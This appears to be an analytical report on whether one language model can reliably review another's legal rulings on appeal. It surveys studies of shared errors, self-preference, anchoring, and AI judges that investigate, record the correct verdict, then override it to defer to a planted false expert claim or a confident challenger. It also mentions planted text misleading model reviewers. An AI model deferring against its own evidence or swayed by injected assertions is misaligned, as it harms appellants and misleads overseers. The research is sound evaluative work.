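| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
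| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

These differences are not necessarily errors. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have been recalling a statute that the people had never read. The questions also included no facts, and the researchers told the models not to reason. On the price of a demonstration permit, the models differed from people in the opposite direction, letting the city charge less than people would. But where the models share a tendency, an appeal from one to another will probably not remove it. If a detainee argues that 60 days is too long, and the first model disagrees because it treats 90 days as normal, the reviewing model is likely to start from a similar number.

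Models may also agree with one another about the quality of legal reasoning without agreeing with people. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks at the level of a Brazilian magistrate, reports that four models marking the answers ranked the candidates almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the markers were responding to real differences in quality. That may be right, but markers that missed the same errors would also produce similar rankings.

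*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the marks that three language models and three people gave to legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models agreed on which versions of the reasoning were better, but their marks followed a different pattern from the human marks and were a poor substitute for them. The quality of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the predicted outcome matched the court's. A reviewing model that upholds a ruling because it is well argued could therefore uphold many wrong ones.

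### Whether models favour their own writing

A reviewing model that reads the first ruling, instead of deciding the case for itself, might also favour that ruling because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. Researchers call this self-preference, and they disagree about how common it is.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside models did. Each model also favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding the models' names barely reduced this bias, which suggests that the judges were responding to the text rather than the names.

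*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in the data it re-examined, though it cites other experiments in which judges favoured related models by 3 to 12 percentage points.

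A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, rather than out of bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by having models judge choices instead of writing. Ten models chose sets of requirements for a story from a shared list, then scored their own and one another's choices. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had chosen it.

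This is a reason to remove the first model's name from the appeal file, which is easy to do but probably won't help much. It is also another reason for the reviewing model to decide the case before it reads the first ruling. A court could test a particular reviewer with a method from *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions. The court would take only answers already known to be wrong and check whether the reviewer accepts its own more often than those of other models.

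Goel and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond a model's own text. They had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and the markers were more generous to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. This correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher marks, but using a different model as the reviewer does not guarantee a neutral review.

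### Choosing a reviewer from a different family

The measured benefit of using a reviewer from another company is small, though the bakery's lawyers would probably ask for one, and the request would be reasonable. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's three Gemini models.

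Hossain and colleagues did find one combination with nearly independent errors. The average correlation between a strong model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. Independent errors are useful only if the reviewer is also accurate. Suppose a model with 92% accuracy decides 1,000 cases and one of these small models hears the appeals, at the same appeal rates as before. Errors rise from 80 to 84, because the reviewer corrects 26 wrong rulings but overturns 30 right ones. A reviewer as accurate as the first model would reduce the errors to 64, even with a correlation of 0.56.

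Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking was too generous to weaker models because it passed wrong answers that both models had given. It was too harsh on stronger models because it failed correct answers to questions that the marking model had got wrong. A weak model reviewing a stronger model's ruling would be too harsh in the same way.

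*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also found mixed results from using a different model as the reviewer. Its best reviewer from a different model caught 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% in the study's main comparison condition. On code, a different model caught slightly more errors (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its complaints was justified (36% against 47%). In an appeal, the code results would mean a few more corrections and many more false reversals.

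A second look can help even if the same model takes it. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons, drawn from long computer tasks rather than law. The checker can concentrate on one disputed claim, compare conflicting answers, look up a source that the first attempt missed, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. In the bakery's case, the reviewing model could consider only whether the email gives up the £200 a day or just accepts the new date. It could also use evidence that the first model never had, such as a note that the manager made during the call.

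## How language models have performed when they review rulings

The experiments on shared errors mostly had models answer questions from scratch. A reviewer has to decide whether someone else's answer should stand, which is a different and less studied task. Some researchers have tested models on this task using legal cases. Others have tested how an earlier result affects a model's judgment, usually with non-legal material.

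### A simulated war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiment is dated, because it used a 2024 model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the model a simulated appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The facts came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the file included briefs and a summary of the trial court's opinion. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the trial court had followed precedent.

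GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The judges followed precedent less closely and were swayed by sympathy. The students' decisions were similar to GPT-4o's.

The researchers then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

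They conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because it decides like a student and few people would appoint students as judges. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment measured what influenced the decisions and nobody had established which way the appeal should have gone. The 31 judges were also split across four versions, so only about eight read each one. It is also doubtful whether an appeal court should depart from precedent for a likeable defendant, since part of its job is to keep the law uniform. If the Upper Tribunal has ruled that cooking "safely" means a low risk every time, Mrs Hale needs a reviewer who applies that ruling.

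But precedents can be bad, and human judges can object to a bad one while still following it. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, discusses the study with Rapoport, a law professor. She explains that she follows binding authority she dislikes, but may say so in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. A model that applies a bad rule without comment gives the higher court no such warning.

Posner has since found the same strict rule-following in a test on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But this strictness may not be a fixed trait of language models. *JusticeAxis* (2026) places newer models on a scale from rigid rule-following to ungrounded discretion. About 94% of GPT-5.6's answers came closest to the intended judgment, and 5% to the rigid one. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google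 model that anyone can download, 20% came closest to the rigid judgment and 45% to ungrounded discretion.

### Finding and correcting errors in judgments

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, used 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some of which they had altered, to test separately whether language models could notice errors and correct them. An altered judgment might name a similar but wrong offence, leave out an offence, set a prison term or fine outside the legal limits, or ignore something that should have changed the sentence.

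OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly sorted 86% of the judgments into sound and faulty. When told what kind of error to fix, it made the right correction only 51% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did better, sorting 92% of the judgments correctly and making the right correction 74% of the time.

The sorting figures make the models look better than they are. The published scores imply that about four in five of the judgments had the same right answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 80%. The weaker results on correction also matter to an appellant, because a reviewer that can tell a sentence is wrong, but not what it should be, can only send the case back to be decided again.

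The planted errors were also fairly clear-cut, and each case had a single defendant. Unlike the bakery's email, which can be read two ways, a fine above the legal maximum is wrong on any reading of the file. None of the planted errors involved an invented precedent or evidence the judge had overlooked.

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real appeals instead. It matched 7,351 Chinese first-instance judgments with the appeal judgments that followed. A model received the first judgment and any new facts, and had to write the appeal judgment. The test used 1,000 cases. The appeal court had reversed the first judgment in half of them, so random guesses about whether it was reversed would be right 50% of the time.

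The best single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the court's outcome in 66.5% of cases. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 matched it in 61.4% of cases, and in 67.2% when the researchers split the work into four stages: identifying the disputed issues, looking up the law, predicting the outcome and writing the judgment.

Outside the test, the appeal courts had reversed only 10.7% of the matched cases, which makes 67% accuracy look much worse. Suppose a reviewer is right 67.2% of the time, both when the court reversed and when it did not. In 1,000 ordinary appeals, it would reverse 72 of the 107 rulings that the court reversed and 293 of the 893 that the court upheld, so it would agree with the court in 672 cases. A reviewer that rejected every appeal would agree in 893 cases, but it would never help anyone with a good case.

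The new facts given to the models came from the appeal court's own judgment, which made the task easier because a judge had already picked out what mattered. But the models did not receive the appellant's arguments, so they had to work out for themselves what was in dispute. Yang and colleagues treated the appeal court's decision as the right answer, although appeal courts can be wrong. The researchers did not test human lawyers on the same task, so the models' results cannot be compared with human performance.

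In both Chinese studies, models built for legal work were the worst at telling whether a ruling should stand. One correctly classified only 26% of the criminal judgments as sound or faulty, and two others matched the appeal court in 35% and 37% of cases. These were mostly small or old models, but a court should not assume that a product sold as legal AI reviews judgments better than a general one.

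### An exam for members of an appeal body

In Yang and colleagues' study, another language model scored the draft judgments, and the best system averaged about 2.5 out of 5. Four legal experts also scored 50 of the cases, and their scores correlated with the model's. A Polish experiment gives less reason to trust scoring by a language model.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears appeals from businesses that think a public body has broken the rules in awarding a contract. Its members must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience and must pass an exam before they join. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour paper in which candidates write a ruling on a given set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, under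 the same conditions as the human candidates.

The researchers gave the models a search system that covered past rulings and a commentary on the procurement statute. For formal points, such as whether the appeal was on time and the business had paid the right fee, a model only had to extract the facts, and ordinary code then chose sentences that people had written in advance. The models had to judge the merits themselves.

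The models did acceptably on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written paper. Their rulings contained invented content, wrong citations of the statute and weak arguments. The researchers had not expected this, because the same systems had done fairly well in trials on past papers. When language models marked the exam answers, their marks often differed from those of the official committee. If a court tested a reviewing model by having another model mark its rulings, the court could therefore wrongly conclude that the reviewing model was ready.

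The result comes from a single sitting of the exam with models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones might well pass. The exam was also easier than the job in one respect, because candidates get a clear statement of the facts, while a Chamber member has to find them in the parties' documents.

### Which model decides

A newer comparison uses real disputes but no human examiners. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, an online service in which randomly chosen members of the public act as jurors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes how language models decided 99 of these disputes under the jurors' rules. All three writers hold posts at Kleros. Federico Ast founded and runs the company, William George directs its research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board.

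ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 disputes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. Both models ruled for the company in the great majority of disputes, so the paper overstates the difference when it calls the results a sign that models can have opposite leanings. Still, a customer was more than four times as likely to win with Claude as with ChatGPT.

They then gave the same disputes to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. In the other 11, ten wins for the customer became wins for the company and one changed the other way, so customers won five disputes instead of 14. In one dispute, a customer denied making a payment of about $60 with a card unused since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that the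 company's defence was weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

Some of the 11 changes could be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same file on different days. But if chance explained them all, a split as uneven as ten to one would occur only about once in 85 comparisons, so the newer version probably requires more proof from customers.

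If Opus 4.7 had made the first decisions and Opus 4.8 had heard an appeal from every loser, deciding each dispute afresh, the company would have overturned ten of its 14 losses and the customers only one of their 85. That result would be alarming for customers. Nobody has established who ought to have won, so it is impossible to tell whether the company's ten reversals would be corrections or new errors. The three writers point out that a company that knows such figures can also write its preferred model into its terms.

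They recommend that parties disclose which model and version will decide, that each side be able to object to it, and that panels of models replace single ones. Disclosure is sensible. The case for panels resembles the case for Kleros's own product, a panel of jurors. A panel of models would do little for customers if the models all leaned the same way.

### Anchoring on the first result

In the Kleros comparison, each model decided without seeing another model's ruling. A reviewer on appeal usually sees the first ruling, which can bias its judgment towards that result, an effect called anchoring.

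In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a failing score, supposedly from an earlier attempt. The researchers had picked that score at random, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt included the score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by 0.7 on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by 14 points, while one small Llama model showed no clear effect.

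A closer look at a few of the models suggested that it made little difference how low the earlier score was, as long as it was a fail. An appeal is similar, because the reviewer learns from the first ruling who lost but seldom how close the decision was.

Another test used a company's real classification data, with correct answers supplied by people. A wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of the model's correct judgments to match it. On appeal, both effects would leave a wrong ruling in place. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first model's corrected 54 of the 60 wrong rulings it reviewed. If seeing the first ruling blocked 48% of those corrections, only 28 would be left, and errors across all 1,000 cases would rise from 55 to 81. Anchoring might also prevent some of the nine false reversals, but 72 errors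 would remain even if it prevented them all.

The first ruling should arguably count for something because, unlike a random score, it is usually right. But appealed rulings are wrong more often than rulings in general (40% against 10% in the same example), so the first ruling deserves less trust on appeal than elsewhere.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier result does not reliably remove that result's influence. In the marking test, neither this warning nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the overall effect, though the warning did improve accuracy on the company's data.

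### Deferring to a false finding despite the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anchoring persists when the reviewer can check the evidence. Four models judged whether AI agents (systems that carry out work in many steps) had succeeded at computer tasks. The judges could run code, open files and query databases. Automatic checks established the correct verdicts.

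The researchers then added a false sentence to the instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite of the judge's earlier verdict. A judge then reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it had got right without the sentence. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but still judged that the agent had failed.

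In 67% of the harmful verdict changes by one of the study's two Claude models, and 75% of those by the other, the judge investigated, wrote down the correct conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the supposed expert. Both models also changed their verdicts more often in the runs where they investigated longest. The relationship was weak, and longer investigations may reflect harder tasks, but there is no sign that more checking protected the models from these errors.

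Suppose the department adds a note to Mrs Hale's file that a medical adviser has confirmed she can cook safely. The adviser never saw the hospital letter. The reviewing model reads the letter, accepts in its ruling that she burned herself twice, and refuses the claim on the ground that the adviser has dealt with the point. The ruling would look careful to a higher court because it discusses the main piece of evidence.

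The sentence's effect depended on its wording and source. The effect was largest when the sentence was attributed to an expert and smallest, though still substantial, when it was attributed to an earlier language model. Asserting that a fault existed influenced the judge far more than asking it to check for that fault. Putting the question "Did the adviser see the hospital letter?" in an appeal file would therefore do less damage than including the adviser's conclusion. Brown and colleagues also tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful changes but also prevented some in which the sentence had led a mistaken judge to the right answer.

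### Following the outcomes of past cases

Many legal tools built on language models search for similar cases and add them to the prompt. The outcomes recorded in those cases can then determine the model's ruling on the new case, even if those outcomes are wrong.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases that differed from the request in only a few details. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a computer game he has played for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play, but an update has removed the feature he bought the game for. When the three past cases ended in refusals, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded outcomes to approvals,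 the model approved it in all six.

Across three current models, switching the outcomes from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The effect depended on how similar the cases were. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the increase was 43 points for close copies of the same request and 9 points for close copies of a different one.

In a benefits appeal, this could lead the second model to treat the first model's mistakes as precedent. If the first model has wrongly refused three people whose seizures resemble Mrs Hale's, a search for similar cases will find those refusals, and the reviewing model may refuse her too, to be consistent. No court has looked at these three refusals, so a tribunal shouldn't follow them as it would a binding ruling from a higher court. The danger is greatest when a system makes the same mistake many times, as Robodebt did,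 because then most of the similar cases were wrongly decided.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers left out the outcomes, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved refusal. Yao and colleagues suggest that the new request looked weak beside the stronger ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human reviewers thought the company should approve, so it was not just a correction. If a search returned three claimants who have seizures every day, having one only every couple of months could count against Mrs Hale, although the legal test does not depend on whether other people are worse off.

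### Giving way to a challenge

An appellant also pressures the reviewer by insisting that the ruling is wrong. A good reviewer changes its mind when the appellant points to a relevant contract clause, but not when the appellant merely sounds sure.

Brown and colleagues found that the judge changed about one in ten of its correct verdicts when someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work said it might be incomplete. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim that the work had failed did more damage than a false claim that it had succeeded. They also cite earlier studies in which models gave way to confident challengers and accepted assertions that contradicted information they already had.

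If appeals work the same way, reviewing models will reverse some correct rulings even though the appellant offers no argument. Suppose the supplier in the oven case deserved to win, and the bakery's appeal contains only the sentence "A specialist in contract law has confirmed that this ruling is plainly wrong." A human judge would ask who the specialist is and what their reasons are. A reviewing model might reread the contract, conclude again in its notes that the supplier should win, and reverse the ruling anyway.

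Anchoring and giving way have opposite effects, but a court can't count on them to cancel out. If someone like Mrs Hale writes two hesitant lines on the appeal form, they may do little to shift a model that leans towards the refusal. A company whose lawyers write with complete confidence may get a correct ruling overturned. The experiments may overstate the problem for appeals in which both sides take part, because they gave nobody the chance to answer the challenge, as the supplier could answer the bakery's claim.

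### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tested one language model's reviews of another's real rulings against an agreed right answer. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

| Study | What the model reviewed | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran | A trial court's decision in a simulated appeal | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Court judgments, some with planted errors | The judgment before the researchers altered it |
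| Yang and colleagues | Real first-instance court judgments | Whatever the appeal court decided |
| Wolters Kluwer | No ruling: each model decided the dispute afresh | Nothing, though the writers compared the results with the jurors' |
| Brown and colleagues | AI agents' work on computer tasks | Automatic checks |

Planted errors are a poor substitute for the errors a language model makes itself. When researchers change the prison term in a finished judgment, the court's reasons still support the original sentence, and a careful reader may notice the mismatch. When a language model misreads the bakery's email, it goes on to write reasons that fit the misreading, so the reviewer receives a ruling that is internally consistent but doesn't match the evidence.

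## Choosing who hears the appeal and testing whether it works

Nobody has tested how well one model corrects another's real rulings, so a court or department that automates appeals has to choose a reviewer without that evidence. It can run the same model again, use a different model, or add models to a panel each time someone appeals. It can also have a model screen appeals for a human reviewer, or let AI make the first decision and involve a person only when someone appeals.

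### Running the same model again

The cheapest appeal is to run the first model again on the same file. This catches accidents, such as a page that failed to load, but it also sometimes gives a different answer for no good reason. In the earlier invented example, a rerun would grant Mrs Hale the benefit about three times in ten, whether or not she qualifies.

Taking the majority of 100 runs removes most of this randomness but keeps any mistake that the model makes consistently. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a post about a voting system called GenLayer, argues that separate runs of one model are statistically independent, like two rolls of the same die. That is true of repeated runs on a single case but not of runs across many cases, which are what matter for appeals.

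Suppose that a model is right in 99% of runs on 900 ordinary cases, but wrong in 90% of runs on another 100 cases with a feature it misreads. One run makes about 99 errors. Two runs are both wrong on about 81 cases, compared with about 10 if one run's errors were independent of the other's. A majority vote of 1,000 runs would get all 100 of the misread cases wrong.

The post treats this shared bias as a separate problem and suggests giving the models different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor. That might help a little, but the post reports no results. A rerun is still worth doing before an appeal, because a result that keeps changing is a good reason to send the case to someone else.

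### Using a different model

A different model can catch some mistakes that a rerun would repeat. Using one is cheap enough for a public body to offer a fresh decision to everyone who loses, including people who cannot afford a lawyer. But strong models from different companies still make many of the same errors, and a weak reviewer can overturn more correct rulings than wrong ones. The best version of this design therefore uses a reviewer that is at least as accurate as the first model and decides the case before seeing the first ruling.

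The organisation that made the decision should not choose the reviewer alone, because the Kleros comparison suggests that it could improve its chances by picking a favourable model. Some organisations can't use this design without staff. For instance, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified people supervise complaints.

### A panel that grows with each appeal

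GenLayer adds more models when someone appeals. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many separate computers maintain. Parties write their agreement as a program, which can include questions in ordinary language, such as whether a supplier delivered what it promised. Computers called validators, each running a language model, answer those questions. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* and GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describe the following steps:

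1. The system picks five validators at random. One of them, the leader, proposes a result. The others run the task with their own models and vote on whether their answers are equivalent to the leader's.
2. If a majority agrees, the result stands provisionally. Anyone can appeal within a short period, 30 minutes according to an interview in DL News, by posting a bond.
3. New validators join, and a vote decides whether to overturn the result.
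4. If the vote passes, the system doubles the panel, keeps its number odd, and picks a new leader, which proposes a new result.
5. The old and new validators all vote on the new proposal.
6. The process can repeat until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond.

Most disputes need only five models, and random selection makes it hard to bribe their operators in advance. This setup could suit two AI agents that disagree over a small payment and need a quick, final answer. In July 2026, the GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched a standard for such disputes, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

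GenLayer relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, but its documents do not show that larger panels are more accurate. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. But if each is right only 40% of the time on a difficult question, those figures fall to 32% and 25%, so enlarging the panel makes a wrong result more likely.

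The documents report no error rate, no test against agreed outcomes and no measure of how often validators err together. The last matters because a panel whose members tend to make the same mistakes has fewer independent votes than members. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* acknowledges that a growing panel approaches the majority view of all the validators, which may or may not be true. If most models think that "The 11th will have to do" gives up the £200 a day, the bakery loses its appeal, and perhaps its bond, however many models join the panel.

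Validators can also lose money by voting against the majority. The post argues that because votes are secret, the truth is the only thing strangers can coordinate on, using the example of a photo of a black dog. The argument is convincing for the photo but much less so for an ambiguous email, where a validator's safest vote is the answer most models would give.

The original validators also vote on the new proposal, which is like letting the official who refused Mrs Hale sit on her tribunal. GenLayer's documents are inconsistent on this, as another page describes a "fresh" panel on appeal. The bond deters pointless appeals, but it also deters deserving appellants who cannot risk the money. Text that a party plants in a submission may mislead both the first model and its reviewers. As of January 2026, GenLayer was still announcing a test network, so there were few real disputes to learn from.

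### A model that screens appeals for a person

Screening saves more human time than any other design in which a person still decides appeals. The Michigan Supreme Court already uses AI to help screen appeals. *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* reports that a model predicted the results of appeals in Brazilian federal courts better than human experts. But a model that predicts a court's decisions can also reproduce the court's mistakes. If judges have been too quick to reject epilepsy claims, an accurate screener will give Mrs Hale's appeal low priority.

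The main danger is that nobody looks at the appeals the model rejects. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, 150 people appeal and 60 of them deserve to win. Suppose the model passes on 80% of the good appeals and 30% of the bad ones. The human reviewer then gets 75 appeals instead of 150, but about one in six of the 75 rejected appeals is good, so 12 people who should have won never have their appeal read by a person.

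The court could avoid this by letting the model decide only the order in which a person reads the appeals. If the court lacks the staff for that, a person should at least read a random sample of the appeals the model rejects. In a sample of 25, about four would have merit, which is enough to show that the model is rejecting valid appeals.

The order in which the model reads the appeals can also affect its decisions. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) examines AI judges that rate many items in one session, as when screening grant proposals for a human panel. Its statistical model of the ratings includes one effect for an item's position and another for the batch as a whole. Mrs Hale's chances should not depend on whose appeal came before hers, so the screener should handle each appeal in a separate session.

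### A person who enters only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that AI should decide first and a person should review the decision only if someone appeals. Most of their examples are medical, such as deciding who gets a donor kidney, but they also intend the idea for lending, hiring and online disputes.

They argue first that if few people appeal, a scarce expert can spend time on disputed cases instead of checking every decision. An appeal also lets the appellant supply information that the system lacks. For example, a kidney allocation program may sensibly use the distance between donor and patient, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, who is far from almost every donor.

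Cohen and colleagues add that involving people at the first stage can make decisions worse, because people are less consistent than algorithms and may be biased. They also think that moral questions get more careful attention on appeal and that being able to appeal makes people trust the process more.

They suggest that reviewers should defer to the machine on narrow questions of accuracy where it outperforms people, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, but judge for themselves whether the system is unfair. They also suggest that a specialist team hear similar appeals together. In one well-known case, a hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of their need. It gave Black patients fewer resources than equally sick white patients, because less had been spent on their care. A team hearing a hundred similar appeals could notice this pattern, which might not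 be visible in one patient's file.

The proposal depends on people appealing. In the invented 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer would not correct the 40 errors that nobody appeals. Cohen and colleagues discuss fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear, all of which could increase the number of unappealed errors. They also suggest rewards for successful appellants and free, legal-aid-style "appeal assistants", which Mrs Hale would need much more than the prospect of a reward.

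Cohen and colleagues have in mind reviewers who would usually work for the organisation that uses the AI, so many of these appeals would really be reconsiderations. They also acknowledge that little direct evidence compares their design with others.

### The Estonian robot judge that never existed

People often cite Estonia as a country that tried this design. In March 2019 Wired reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) described the reported plan, in which an algorithm would read the documents and decide contract disputes worth up to €7,000, and the loser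 could appeal to a human judge.

In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (February 2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did plan to automate its payment order procedure, a simple process for debt claims that handled about half of all civil cases. Software already generated the documents, and court officials ran the procedure. The ministry was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and remove names from judgments.

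AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders based on the information the parties supply. This involves far less judgment than deciding whether a bakery's email waived a payment, so it provides no evidence about how well appeals from an AI judge to a human would work.

### Whether the human reviewer reads the file

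A human reviewer is useful only if they check the case. In Los Angeles, court staff check up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. Files average about 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen legal requirements. Staff spend about four minutes on each file, or just over four seconds a page.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as missing proof of who owned the debt. The court used no AI in these decisions, so having a hurried person hear an appeal instead of a machine does not guarantee a real check.

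They then had 66 law students review such cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half the reviews used an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. The assisted students were right about 5 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. When a creditor had asked for too much money, unassisted students caught this in 11 of 18 reviews and assisted students in 17.

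The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that students working without it avoided. This is encouraging, though the task suited the assistant. A student can quickly check a quoted date of last payment, but cannot use a quotation to find out whether Mrs Hale cooks safely. The students also had a checklist and more time than court staff, and they were checking requests at first instance, not hearing appeals.

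Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends on how people use the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which risk scores influenced judges less over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were coming to depend on them. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The judges mostly used the assistant for research and writing. The fall in appeals could mean that the rulings improved, or that better-written rulings made mistakes harder to spot.

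People who oversee a system that is nearly always right may be the hardest to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied this situation and concluded that giving them meaningful help is far from simple. In *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026), Schwartz, who is a judge, worries less about obvious errors than about persuasive analysis that leaves a judge less room to think independently.

A human reviewer should read Mrs Hale's letters and record a view before opening the model's ruling, which may help them avoid repeating the model's errors. In the legal experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged more accurately when they decided before seeing an incorrect AI assessment than when they saw it first. Seeing a correct assessment first helped in one experiment, but the larger experiment found no significant benefit. A model's summary of the letters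 may leave out the burns, so a reviewer who relies on it may form that first view from an incomplete file.

To find out whether its reviewers read the files, an organisation can occasionally give them a draft ruling with a known, serious error. It should never send these drafts to real claimants. If reviewers sign most of the flawed drafts, the organisation should give them fewer cases or stop describing their work as a review.

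### Testing a reviewer

The same kind of test works for a person, a model or a combination of the two. It starts with a set of cases with agreed outcomes. Several qualified people should decide each case separately, without seeing any model's answer. Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants check every case and used the majority answer, which is reasonable for factual requirements. Experts will sometimes disagree on cases that require judgment. Leaving those cases out makes the test easier than real appeals, so the organisation should include them and report them separately.

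This preparation is slow but necessary. The experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) began with Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but the answer key failed its quality checks, so the main results do not use that data. Having another model mark the test is not a good shortcut. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct legal analysis and had it mark the Polish exam, but it gave higher marks than the human examiners did and largely overlooked the legal weaknesses they had identified. GPT-4o is an old model, but anyone who wants to rely on a newer one should first check that it can mark accurately.

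Next, the organisation needs a test set with both wrong rulings and plenty of correct ones. It can create some of the wrong rulings by altering correct ones and rewriting the reasons to fit the new mistake, but it should also include mistakes the first model made by itself. It can then measure the correction rate on the wrong rulings and the false reversal rate on the correct ones.

The reviewer should decide each case twice, once with the first ruling visible and once without it. In the classification test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, showing the model the wrong earlier label nearly halved its corrections, but telling it only that the item was a revision made almost no difference. If a reviewing model shows a similar gap, the court should hide the first ruling until the model has decided.

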